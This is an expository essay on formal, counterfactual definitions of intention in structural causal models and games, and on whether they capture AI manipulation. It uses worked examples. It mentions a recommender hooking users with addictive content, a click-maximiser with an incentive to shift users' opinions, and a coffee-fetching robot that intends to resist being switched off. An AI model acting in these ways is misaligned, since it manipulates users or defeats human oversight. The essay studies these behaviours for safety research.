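# Formal definitions of intention and deception in causal games, and whether they fit manipulation

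## Causal games and the question of manipulation

Manipulation is a way of influencing someone that is neither coercion, as when a robber pulls a knife, nor rational persuasion, as when a friend lays out the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and can charm her, nag her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty or threaten to sulk. People commonly call such tactics manipulative. But not all influence that falls between coercion and rational persuasion seems manipulative. Few would object to dressing up for an interview, though it gives the interviewer very little evidence about the candidate. Many philosophers therefore look to the influencer's aims for what distinguishes manipulation. For example, a surgeon may have to describe an operation as having either a 90%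 survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear the survival rate, so the surgeon can't avoid influencing the choice, but may or may not have picked the wording in order to get a yes.

Aims are hard to observe in people, and even harder in software. Since 2018 several computer scientists have tried to identify them by asking what an agent would do if certain outcomes were guaranteed. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would stop if they were bound to grow anyway. This test gave them a definition of intention and then, in 2023, a definition of deception. It may not give them one of manipulation, because a manipulator need not make anyone believe anything false, and some influence looks manipulative although nobody seems to have intended it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan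 and colleagues (2023) worry about unintended influence in particular. A recommender that maximises engagement might nudge viewers into a long video series that they keep watching only because of the time they have already spent on it, even if no designer wanted this.

### Structural causal models

The test compares what an agent did with what it would have done had things been different, and that takes a model in which "had things been different" has an exact meaning. The usual choice is the structural causal model, which is associated above all with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of a set of variables. Each variable $V$ has some direct causes, its parents $\mathrm{Pa}(V)$, and a random input $E_V$ of its own, and a function $f_V$ fixes its value:

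$$V = f_V(\mathrm{Pa}(V), E_V).$$

The arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. A probability distribution $P$ describes the random inputs, which are independent of one another in the simplest version. A *setting* assigns a value to every random input, and the functions then determine everything else, so all the randomness in the model comes from these inputs.

An *intervention* on a variable $V$ replaces the function $f_V$ that determines its value. The simplest kind, written $do(V = v)$, holds $V$ at the value $v$. A softer kind replaces $f_V$ with another function, which may give $V$ different parents. Both kinds can change only $V$ and the variables downstream of it. Guaranteeing an outcome is an intervention in this sense.

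### A recommender with one decision

The model so far has no agent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adds one with an extended version called the structural causal influence model, which has three kinds of variable. Chance variables behave as before. Utility variables take real values, and the agent tries to make their sum large. A decision variable has no function until the agent supplies one, called a *policy* and written $\pi$, which can depend only on what the agent observes. Arrows into a decision are called *information links*. An arrow from $X$ to $D$ means that the agent knows $X$ when it chooses $D$. Adding a policy gives an ordinary structural causal model again, so a policy and a setting together fix every value.

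Their running example is a content recommender, which they adapted from Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In that earlier study a standard Q-learning algorithm (a program that learns by trial and error how much each action is worth) learned to make recommendations that shifted the content preferences of simulated users. The adapted version is far smaller and has four variables:

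- The user's preference $X$ is comedy or drama, with probability 0.5 each.
- The content $D$ is comedy, drama or addictive. The system chooses it after observing $X$.
- The user's response $H$ is to watch if the content matches the preference or is addictive, and otherwise not to watch.
- The system's utility $U$ is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

The only random input that matters is the one behind $X$, so there are two settings to consider. The expected utility of a policy is its utility in each setting, weighted by the probability of that setting:

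$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_{e} P(e)\, U_\pi(e).$$

| Policy | Utility if the user prefers comedy | Utility if the user prefers drama | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful: show what the user prefers | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| Addictive: always show addictive content | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| Always show comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

Ward and colleagues name the helpful and the addictive policy as the two optimal ones, but strictly there are four. The system has three options in each of two settings, which makes nine deterministic policies, and the two that match one kind of user and hook the other also earn 1. These two mixed policies make little difference here, but they must be included when a definition quantifies over "every alternative policy".

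The helpful policy depends on the information link. Without the link, the system can't match a preference because it doesn't observe it. Showing everyone comedy then earns 0.5, as does showing everyone drama, and addictive content is the only way to earn 1.

The example also shows how intervening differs from observing. If the system follows the helpful policy and we see it show comedy, we can infer that the user likes comedy and will certainly watch. If we instead force it to show comedy, by $do(D = \text{comedy})$, we learn nothing about the user, who watches with probability 0.5. We can also intervene on the user, setting $H$ to "watch" only when the content matches the user's preference. The addictive policy's utility then drops from 1 to 0, because this user is not tempted by addictive content, while the helpful policy's utility stays at 1.

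Working out what would have happened in a particular case takes three steps. Suppose the system always shows comedy, and this user didn't watch. The first step is to infer the setting from the evidence: the user must prefer drama. The second is to intervene with $do(D = \text{drama})$ while keeping the setting fixed. The third is to run the functions forward, which shows that the user would have watched. The definitions of intention and deception need comparisons of this kind, so they use structural causal models rather than just a table of probabilities.

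The helpful and addictive policies would produce the same watch time and so the same score for the system, but most people would object only to the addictive one. Their objection can't be that the system changed the user's tastes, as it did in the original simulation, because no arrow runs from $D$ to $X$. It also can't be that the user came to believe something false, because the model has no variable for the user's beliefs. Pointing to the system's incentive to keep people watching wouldn't settle much either. Carroll and colleagues count an incentive as present whenever a behaviour raises a system's reward in training, and they stress that a system may fail to act on one because of limited data, too little training or a search that got stuck on a mediocre policy. They use intent to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives.

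### From one agent to several

In the recommender the user is part of the environment and responds by a fixed rule. Deception and manipulation usually involve a second party who chooses. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, supply the model for this, the structural causal game, in which decision and utility variables belong to several agents. Each agent $i$ has a policy $\pi^i$, and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the others. An agent's expected utility now depends on both, so there is no such thing as its best policy in isolation. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by departing alone:

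$$\mathbb{E}_{(\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i})}[U^i] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i})}[U^i] \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \hat\pi^i,$$

where $U^i$ is the sum of agent $i$'s utility variables.

Hammond and colleagues use a job market as their worked example. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability one half each, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree but not whether they are hard-working. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In one equilibrium, everybody goes to university. The system hires all graduates and hires non-graduates with probability at most 3/5, so a lazy worker who skips university can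 expect at most 5 × 3/5 = 3, the same as a lazy graduate gets. Workers average 3.5. In another equilibrium, nobody goes to university, the system hires people without degrees, and every worker gets 5. A third equilibrium, with partly random choices, gives workers 4 on average. Because the worker's payoff depends on the equilibrium, they define the answer to a question about it as a set, with one member for each equilibrium.

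Interventions also get more complicated, because players may react to them. Suppose someone forces every worker to attend university. If the firm knows this before it settles on a policy, it hires the graduates, because half of them are hard workers and hiring them all brings an expected gain of 0.5, while rejecting them all brings an expected loss of 0.5. Workers then average 3.5. If the firm doesn't know, and has already settled into the equilibrium in which nobody studies, its policy towards graduates is arbitrary, because it never expected to meet any. It may reject them all, which leaves workers at −1.5, the average cost of a degree. Hammond and colleagues call the first a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy one. In their framework, either every player can respond to a given intervention or none can. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework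 to interventions that only some players see, which is closer to the position of a manipulator and a target.

A hooked user is hard to model if the recommender is made into a game. Let $H$ be the user's own decision, and let the user observe both the content and their own preference. Suppose watching matching content is worth 1 to the user, watching addictive content −1 and switching off 0. Then the user watches no addictive content in any Nash equilibrium, because switching off is always better than watching it. To get a hooked user, the modeller must either include the craving in the user's utility, which makes showing addictive content look like a benefit to the user, or drop the assumption that the user replies optimally. Causal games allow the second option, since the modeller can specify other rules by which agents arrive at their policies, but the standard solution concept rules out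 the sort of weakness a manipulator might exploit. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the user as a chance variable.

### The agent's beliefs or the world

The variables, functions and probabilities in any of these models can describe either the situation as the agent believes it to be, rightly or wrongly, or the situation as it is. Ward and colleagues call the first reading standard for judging intent, because what people intend depends on what they believe. They find the second more useful to an observer whose only evidence is the agent's behaviour.

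They retell an old philosophical example that shows how far the two can diverge. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In a model of the world, the pedestrian and the uncle are one person, so Louis's driving kills the man he wanted dead, but in Louis's own model they are two people, and what happens to the pedestrian doesn't affect the uncle.

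The same can happen to the recommender. Suppose its model contains the user who is never tempted, while real users are. In that model, the addictive policy earns 0 and the helpful one earns 1, so the recommender shows people what they like. An observer with the correct model would see that the two policies were equally good and might wrongly conclude that the recommender chose the helpful one to avoid harm.

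The modeller must also judge which variables to include in such a diagram. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is often unclear, and that an AI system may not distinguish a person's preferences from their beliefs. In the recommender example, the modeller supplied the category "addictive". A real system trained on clicks might have nothing that corresponds to it.

Agents can have different models of the same situation, but causal games in their basic form allow only one. Players may observe different things, as the worker and the firm do, but Hammond and colleagues assume that they all know the same functions and probabilities. This is a strong assumption about someone who doesn't understand how an app holds their attention. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe a variant in which each player has private beliefs about which causal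 graph is true and about what the others believe. However, this variant allows no direct causal path from one player's decision to another's, which excludes games in which one player chooses a message and the other reads it before deciding what to do.

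## What it means to intend an outcome

With a model of what an agent believes and wants, we can state the test from the plant-watering example exactly. We guarantee the outcome, let the agent do something else, and see whether it is any worse off. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and mentions that a well-known book on multi-agent systems described the search for one as the road to hell. An older tradition in computer science builds agents out of explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Ward and colleagues object that it usually treats intention as a primitive and doesn't combine easily with statistical learning. The counterfactual test instead defines intention using the probabilities, utilities and causal links already in the model.

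### Affecting a variable and bringing about a value

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) expresses the test using structural causal models. It defines intention in two stages. The first identifies the variables the agent was trying to affect, and the second identifies the values it wanted them to take.

Let $u_a(e)$ be the agent's utility in setting $e$ if it takes action $a$. Let $u_{a',\,O' \leftarrow O'_a}(e)$ be its utility in the same setting if it takes another action $a'$, while an intervention gives the variables in $O'$ the values they would have had under $a$. The agent *intends to affect* the variables $O$ by doing $a$ if some set $O'$ that contains $O$ satisfies

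$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,u_a(e)\;\le\;\max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)}\;\sum_{e} P(e)\,u_{a',\,O' \leftarrow O'_a}(e)$$

and no smaller subset of $O'$ does. $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ is the reference set, the alternatives against which we compare $a$. The left side is what the agent expects from its action. The right side is the best it could expect from an alternative if the variables in $O'$ were going to turn out the same way regardless. If the right side is at least as large, the effect on $O'$ was all that the action had going for it.

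In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and Sibella's is worth nothing. Leaving aside the risk of prison, planting the bomb is worth 100 and not planting it is worth 0. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would also be worth 100, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Guaranteeing both deaths would have the same effect, but that set isn't minimal because guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough, so Sibella's death is a side effect.

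Now suppose that each death is worth 50. If only Rufus were certain to die, Louis would get 50 by leaving the bomb at home and 100 by planting it, so he would still plant it. The same goes for Sibella. Under a test that guarantees only one outcome at a time, Louis would therefore intend neither death. This is why the definition allows a larger set $O'$. If both deaths were guaranteed, Louis would also get 100 by leaving the bomb at home. Guaranteeing only one is not enough, so he intends to affect both.

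Which outcomes count as intended depends on the reference set, the alternatives with which the chosen action is compared. In another of their examples, a philanthropist, Daniel, chooses between two programmes. The first supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, the second 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and running either programme costs 1, so the first is worth 8, the second 6, and doing nothing 0. He picks the first. If we compare it with both alternatives, guaranteeing the 5 schools makes the second programme worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8, while guaranteeing the 4 clinics makes it worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. It would follow that Daniel intends to affect the schools but not the clinics, which is wrong. If we compare the first programme only with doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools makes doing nothing worth 5 and guaranteeing the clinics makes it worth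 4, both less than 8. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 9, so he intends to affect both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set include a natural default, often doing nothing, and what society regards as the moral choice, if there is one. They accept that people may disagree about the right set. Different sets sometimes suit different questions. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he took the job both for the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he took it only to impress her.

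Knowing which variables the agent wanted to affect isn't enough. A doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the patient may die on the table, but the doctor didn't intend the death. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a second definition. An agent *intends to bring about* $O = o$ by doing $a$ if:

- it intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$;
- $O = o$ is possible under $a$, in the sense that it happens in some setting with positive probability;
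- no other value that $O$ could take under $a$ has higher expected utility.

The cure meets the third condition, but the death does not. The condition also implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot and no lesser prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" would be a better word, and that a ticket holder might be happy with any large prize. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, calls the condition quite extreme in some situations, because an outcome can be good enough without being the best.

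### From one outcome to outcomes in particular settings

Ward and colleagues keep the first stage more or less intact and replace the second. They arrive at their definition in three steps.

An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 10, starting the fire at −1 and the destruction of the car at −2. Starting the fire is then worth 7 to him, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If he were going to get the payment anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he intends to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth −2, and he would still start the fire. He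 therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he foresees it.

The second step deals with mixed motives. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants to look good to her friends and likes the tax deduction. None of these would be enough alone. Say that each is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so that donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Guaranteeing one benefit makes keeping the money worth only 4. Guaranteeing two makes it worth 8, which is enough. An agent therefore intends an outcome if it belongs to some smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would make an alternative just as good. Here the smallest sets are the three pairs, and each benefit belongs to two of them. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also starts to receive, belongs to none. (With these numbers the definition has an odd corner: Alice intends each benefit, and any two together, but not all three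 as a single package, because the set of all three isn't minimal.)

In the last and most distinctive step, Ward and colleagues ask what the agent intends in each setting, and require the set of settings to be minimal as well. Suppose a spy signals to enemy submarines to lead them into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. He intends them to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east, and west where the mines are in the west, so it would be misleading to say simply that he intends them to go east. In some settings the signal doesn't get through and a submarine hits the mines by itself. The spy is glad, but he didn't intentionally cause it.

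### The definition in full

To guarantee an outcome in some settings and not in others, we need an intervention that depends on the setting. Ward and colleagues call it a *contextual intervention*. Take a variable $Y$ with its usual function $f^Y$, a replacement function $I^Y$, and a set of settings $w^Y$. The contextual intervention is

$$I^Y_{w^Y}(\mathrm{pa}^Y, e) = \begin{cases} I^Y(\mathrm{pa}^Y) & \text{if } e \in w^Y,\\ f^Y(\mathrm{pa}^Y) & \text{if } e \notin w^Y, \end{cases}$$

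where $\mathrm{pa}^Y$ stands for the values of $Y$'s parents. Inside $w^Y$ the replacement takes over, and outside it the world runs as normal. Since the rule has to "know" the whole setting, $Y$ may now depend on random inputs that belong to other variables. This does no harm in a thought experiment, but it shows that the guarantee needn't be something anyone could arrange in practice.

Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $O$ a set of variables and $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ the set of reference policies we compare $\pi$ with. In a setting $e$, the agent *intentionally causes* what happens to the variables in $O$ if three conditions hold.

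1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that contains $O$, and for each $Y$ in $\mathbf{Y}$ a set of settings $w^Y$. For the variables in $O$, these sets all include $e$.
2. Some reference policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}}\Big].$$
3. $\mathbf{Y}$ and every $w^Y$ are minimal: if we drop a variable, or drop a setting from any $w^Y$, the inequality fails.

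The sums run over the agent's utility variables. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy $\pi$, and the right side is the utility it expects if it follows $\hat\pi$ instead, with some variables held to their values under $\pi$. $\mathbf{W}$ collects the sets $w^Y$, and the subscript $\mathbf{Y}_{\pi\mid\mathbf{W}}$ means that each variable $Y$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$ in the settings in $w^Y$, and the value that results from $\hat\pi$ in all others. Requiring the set of variables to be minimal excludes side effects such as Alice's car, and requiring the sets of settings to be minimal excludes luck such as the blundering submarine. Ward and colleagues call this *subjective* intention when the model represents the agent's own beliefs and utility, to distinguish it from a behavioural version that depends only on how the agent's policy changes.

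The 2024 definition does not say explicitly whether minimality is judged against one reference policy or the whole reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge it against the best action in the reference set. The third condition of the 2024 definition refers back to an inequality about one particular $\hat\pi$, so the natural reading is that minimality concerns only that policy. The paper's proofs also use a single $\hat\pi$. The difference matters for the recommender.

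### The recommender against "always comedy"

Suppose the recommender from the previous section follows the addictive policy, and the only reference policy is to show everyone comedy. The addictive policy earns 1 and the reference policy earns 0.5, so the inequality fails when nothing is guaranteed. The variable of interest is the user's response $H$.

| Policy | Where watching is guaranteed | Utility if the user prefers comedy | Utility if the user prefers drama | Expected utility |
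|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive | nowhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | nowhere | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy | drama setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | comedy setting | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always drama | nowhere | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always drama | comedy setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Guaranteeing that drama fans will watch raises the value of "always comedy" to 1, so the inequality holds. The guarantee is minimal because it covers only one variable in one setting. The system therefore intentionally causes drama fans to watch.

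It doesn't follow that the system intentionally causes comedy fans to watch. They would have watched under "always comedy" too, so guaranteeing that they watch changes nothing. The inequality holds if we guarantee watching in both settings, but it still holds if we drop the comedy setting. To get the result for comedy fans, we need another reference policy, such as "always drama", which loses exactly those users. With both policies in the reference set, the system intentionally causes watching in both settings, one relative to each policy. Ward and colleagues state the result for the addictive policy without doing this calculation. The result depends on the reference set containing, for each kind of user, a policy under which that user would have left.

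A reference set can also include too much. Suppose it includes the helpful policy, which shows people what they like and also earns 1. The addictive policy does no better than this one, so the inequality already holds with nothing guaranteed. If we judge minimality against each reference policy separately, "always comedy" still yields the intention. If we judge it against the best reference policy, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, the empty set is always the minimal one and the recommender intends nothing. Their approach therefore needs a reference set without ties for first place.

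The helpful policy passes the same test as the addictive one. It also earns 1 and has "always comedy" as an inferior alternative, so it intentionally causes drama fans to watch. In this model, the two recommenders have the same intention regarding the user's response and differ only in the content they choose to get that response.

We can show the difference by adding a variable $K$, which is 1 if the user feels a craving and 0 if not. Addictive content produces the craving, and the user watches if the content matches their taste or if $K = 1$. For the addictive policy, guaranteeing the craving among drama fans is enough to raise "always comedy" to 1, so the system intentionally causes the craving. For the helpful policy, $K$ is 0 whether the system shows people what they like or shows everyone comedy. Guaranteeing that value changes nothing, so the helpful system has no intention concerning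 cravings. The definition distinguishes the two systems only if the modeller includes the craving, which is what makes one of them objectionable.

### Means and mistaken beliefs

The craving is a means to an end, and the definition counts means as intended. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. If the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility, each of the three steps subtracts 1, and missing any step means no coffee, then the robot's plan has a utility of 7.

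If the alternative is to do nothing, its value is 0. Guaranteeing the coffee raises that to 10, so the robot intends the coffee. The robot also intends to get the beans. Guaranteeing them alone would leave an idle robot with beans and no coffee, but the definition only requires that some minimal set contain them. If the beans, the working machine and the robot's staying switched on are all guaranteed, the coffee follows and doing nothing is worth 10. Without any one of the three, it is worth 0. The robot therefore intends all three steps as well as the coffee, and resisting an attempt to switch it off is as much an intended step as getting the beans. The result is the same under a more natural comparison, with the policy that does everything except get the beans, which would be worth 8 if the beans were there anyway. Ward and colleagues use the example to show that their definition captures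 instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else and which AI safety researchers discuss widely.

These calculations all use the agent's own model. This settles the case of the nephew who unknowingly runs over the uncle he was on his way to murder. He doesn't intend the pedestrian's death, because he takes the pedestrian for a stranger, and guaranteeing that death wouldn't make any alternative more attractive to him. He also doesn't intentionally cause his uncle's death by hitting the pedestrian, because he doesn't believe that hitting the pedestrian will kill his uncle. He does intend to kill his uncle by carrying out the plan he had for later that day.

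Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdict differently. They also define intending an *action*. An agent intends an action if it took that action, could have done something else, and expected the action to turn out at least as well as any alternative. The nephew would have preferred not to hit anyone, so he didn't intend the action, and the question of what he intended by it doesn't arise.

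### The user who falls asleep

The two definitions often agree. Ward and colleagues give a case like that of the lung patient, in which a surgical robot operates on a patient who will probably die even with surgery and will certainly die without it. Suppose survival is worth 1 and the operation succeeds in 20% of cases, so operating is worth 0.2 and withholding surgery is worth 0. In the setting where surgery would succeed, guaranteeing survival raises the value of withholding surgery to 0.2, so the robot intends survival there. In the setting where surgery would fail, the patient dies either way, so guaranteeing death changes nothing and the robot doesn't intend it. The 2018 definition also excludes the death, but for a different reason, which is that survival is the better of the two possible outcomes.

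They differ when the best outcome is a matter of luck. Ward and colleagues imagine that the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system a very high reward that it did nothing to bring about. Suppose $H$ now has three values: not watching, worth 0; watching, worth 1; and playing all night to a sleeping user, worth 3. The user falls asleep with probability 0.2 whatever the system shows, prefers comedy with probability 0.4, and prefers drama with probability 0.4. The addictive policy has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. "Always comedy" has an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, because a user who prefers drama doesn't watch.

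Under the 2018 definition, the system intends to affect $H$, because fixing $H$ at the values it takes under the addictive policy would raise "always comedy" to 1.4. The best value $H$ can then take is playing all night, so the system intends to bring about that outcome, the only one it has no influence over. It doesn't intend to bring about ordinary watching, even though that is why it chose the policy. Under the 2024 definition, guaranteeing the outcome among drama fans raises "always comedy" by 0.4, to 1.4, so the system intentionally causes them to watch. The guarantee changes nothing in the setting where the user sleeps, so minimality excludes that setting.

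One could defend the 2018 definition by redrawing the model, with sleep as one variable and watching while awake as another. The system would then intend to affect only the second variable, whose best value is watching. This repairs the case, but the modeller has to know beforehand which parts of an outcome are luck and give them their own variables, whereas the settings in the newer definition separate them automatically. The newer definition also handles the lottery better, since it can count several good outcomes as intended. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense, then in at least one setting it intentionally causes that variable's outcome. The proof starts with a guarantee that covers all settings and removes settings until no more can be removed. Some must remain, because otherwise the variable wouldn't have belonged to a minimal set.

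### Causes, paths and incentives

The sleeping user illustrates a general result. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. They use Halpern's definition of actual cause. Roughly, an event $C$ is an actual cause of $O$ if both happened, changing $C$ would have changed $O$ with some (possibly empty) set of other variables held at their actual values, and $C$ contains nothing superfluous. Holding other variables fixed handles cases with a backup cause. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but if she hadn't, Billy would have thrown his and broken it anyway. Her throw is still an actual cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw, the bottle would not have broken without it.

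The proof uses the fact that the set of settings in which the outcome is guaranteed is minimal. If the outcome in setting $e$ would have been the same under the reference policy, guaranteeing it there changes nothing, so a minimal set would not include $e$. For every $e$ in the set, the outcome must therefore differ between the two policies, which makes the decision a cause of the outcome. So an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have happened under every policy.

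This argument proves more than the theorem states. It doesn't need to hold any other variables fixed, so it shows that the decision is a "but for" cause of the outcome, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. If Suzy knows that Billy is ready to throw, she doesn't intentionally break the bottle on this definition, although she is an actual cause of its breaking.

A second pair of results lets us rule out some intentions from the graph alone. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome of $O$, the graph must contain a directed path from its decision $D$ through $O$ to one of its utility variables. If no path led from $D$ to $O$, the reference policy would leave $O$ as it was, and if no path led from $O$ to utility, guaranteeing $O$ would gain the agent nothing. Either way we could drop $O$ from the set, which contradicts minimality. In the example of Bob's garage, an arrow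 runs from the fire to Alice's car. But if Bob is indifferent to the car, no arrow runs from it to his utility, so he does not intend the fire's effect on it.

Conversely, whenever a graph has such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some choice of functions and probabilities. The proof constructs an example in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, the agent's policy sends the highest value down the path, and all reference policies send the lowest. If $O$ is guaranteed to take the high value, the reference policies achieve everything that the agent's own policy does. A path therefore shows only that the agent could intend the outcome.

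The same criterion had already appeared in work on incentives. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$. Suppose the agent could let a decision $d$ affect $X$ and nothing else, while everything else went on as under its optimal policy $\pi^*$. Would its expected utility change? In symbols, there is an incentive, given what the agent observes, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ some decision $d$ gives

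$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_U U_{X_d} \,\Big|\, \mathrm{pa}^D\Big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_U U \,\Big|\, \mathrm{pa}^D\Big],$$

where $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$, and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes. They prove that a graph allows such an incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility variable.

They apply this to a system that picks posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift opinions, perhaps by stirring strong emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the incentive disappears and, by the theorem of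 Ward and colleagues, so does any intention to change opinions. The remedy works only if the model predicts the clicks of the user as they originally were. A model trained on people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed could bring the incentive back.

An incentive and an intention can differ even within the same graph, because the definition of an incentive quantifies over all optimal policies, while intention concerns the policy the agent actually follows. In the recommender example with the craving variable $K$, the helpful policy is optimal, and switching the craving on or off wouldn't change its utility, since its users watch anyway. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on the craving. But a system that follows the addictive policy intends the craving. Someone who checked only for instrumental control incentives would find one on watching but would miss this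 intention.

### Ashton's desiderata

The examples so far test whether the definition gives sensible answers. Criminal law offers another standard, since courts have long had to decide what people intended. The 2021 version of Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* draws mainly on English and American law to list twelve requirements for any definition of intent for algorithms. Ward and colleagues use seven of them, leaving out preconditions such as the agent's freedom to act otherwise, and claim that their definition meets six of the seven.

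| Desideratum | What Ward and colleagues claim |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Met: the decision is an actual cause in the agent's model |
| The result need only be foreseeable, not likely | Met: any probability above zero is enough |
| Foreseeability and causation depend on the agent's own view | Met: the model is the agent's |
| Intent doesn't depend on success | Met: intent depends on the agent's model, not on reality |
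| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | Met: as with the coffee robot |
| Side effects can be indirectly intended | Not met: the definition covers only direct intent |
| Intending a future result requires commitment to the future action | Met: choosing a policy fixes later decisions |

Some of these have a legal basis. Ashton supports the second with the example of an assassin who shoots from so far away that he will almost certainly miss. If he hits his target, he still intended to, because otherwise long shots would carry no legal risk. The fifth has a precedent in an English case in which a man bribed a mayor because he wanted to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt an official, whatever his further purpose.

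The claim about success needs some qualification. Suppose the assassin values the victim's death at 100 and has a 1% chance of hitting. Shooting then has an expected value of 1, and not shooting has an expected value of 0. If the death were guaranteed in the setting where the bullet hits, not shooting would also be worth 1, so he intentionally causes the death in that setting. In the far more likely setting where he misses, the victim survives whether he shoots or not, and he intentionally causes nothing. To count this as an attempt, we have to ask what he would have intentionally caused in the settings he was hoping for. The definition allows this, but its central phrase, "intentionally causes", applies only to outcomes that occur. The older "intends to bring about" fits attempts more directly, because it requires only that the outcome be possible.

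The unmet desideratum, that a definition should cover *oblique intent*, was left out on purpose. In English law, oblique intent can make someone guilty of murder if they blow up a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers are virtually certain to die. Neither the 2018 nor the 2024 definition counts those deaths as intended.

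## Where the test and the agent's reasons come apart

Ward and colleagues left the passengers' deaths out because they want their definition to identify an agent's reasons, and the owner of the plane doesn't plant the bomb in order to kill anyone. We can therefore judge the definition by whether the outcomes it counts as intended are the ones the agent acted to bring about. It fails if it omits an outcome that was one of the agent's reasons or includes one that wasn't.

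### The adviser's commission

An invented example, not taken from the 2018 or 2024 paper, shows how the test can miss a motive. A financial adviser values her client's benefit at 10, her own commission at 3 and the effort of advising at −5. Advising is therefore worth 8 to her, and keeping quiet is worth 0. If the client were going to benefit anyway, keeping quiet would be worth 10, more than advising, so the benefit alone is a minimal set. If only the commission were guaranteed, keeping quiet would be worth 3, and she would still advise. The commission therefore belongs to no minimal set and has the same status as the newsletter Alice gets for her donation, even though the adviser wants the money and counted it when she decided.

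Alice's three motives for giving to charity all counted as intended because none was enough on its own, but the adviser has one motive that would be enough and a second, smaller one.

The commission's status also varies with the effort involved, and in an odd way:

| Cost of advising | Value of advising | Keeping quiet, benefit guaranteed | Keeping quiet, commission guaranteed | Keeping quiet, both guaranteed | What she intends |
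|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 13 | both, as a pair |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 13 | the benefit only |
| 11 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 13 | each on its own |

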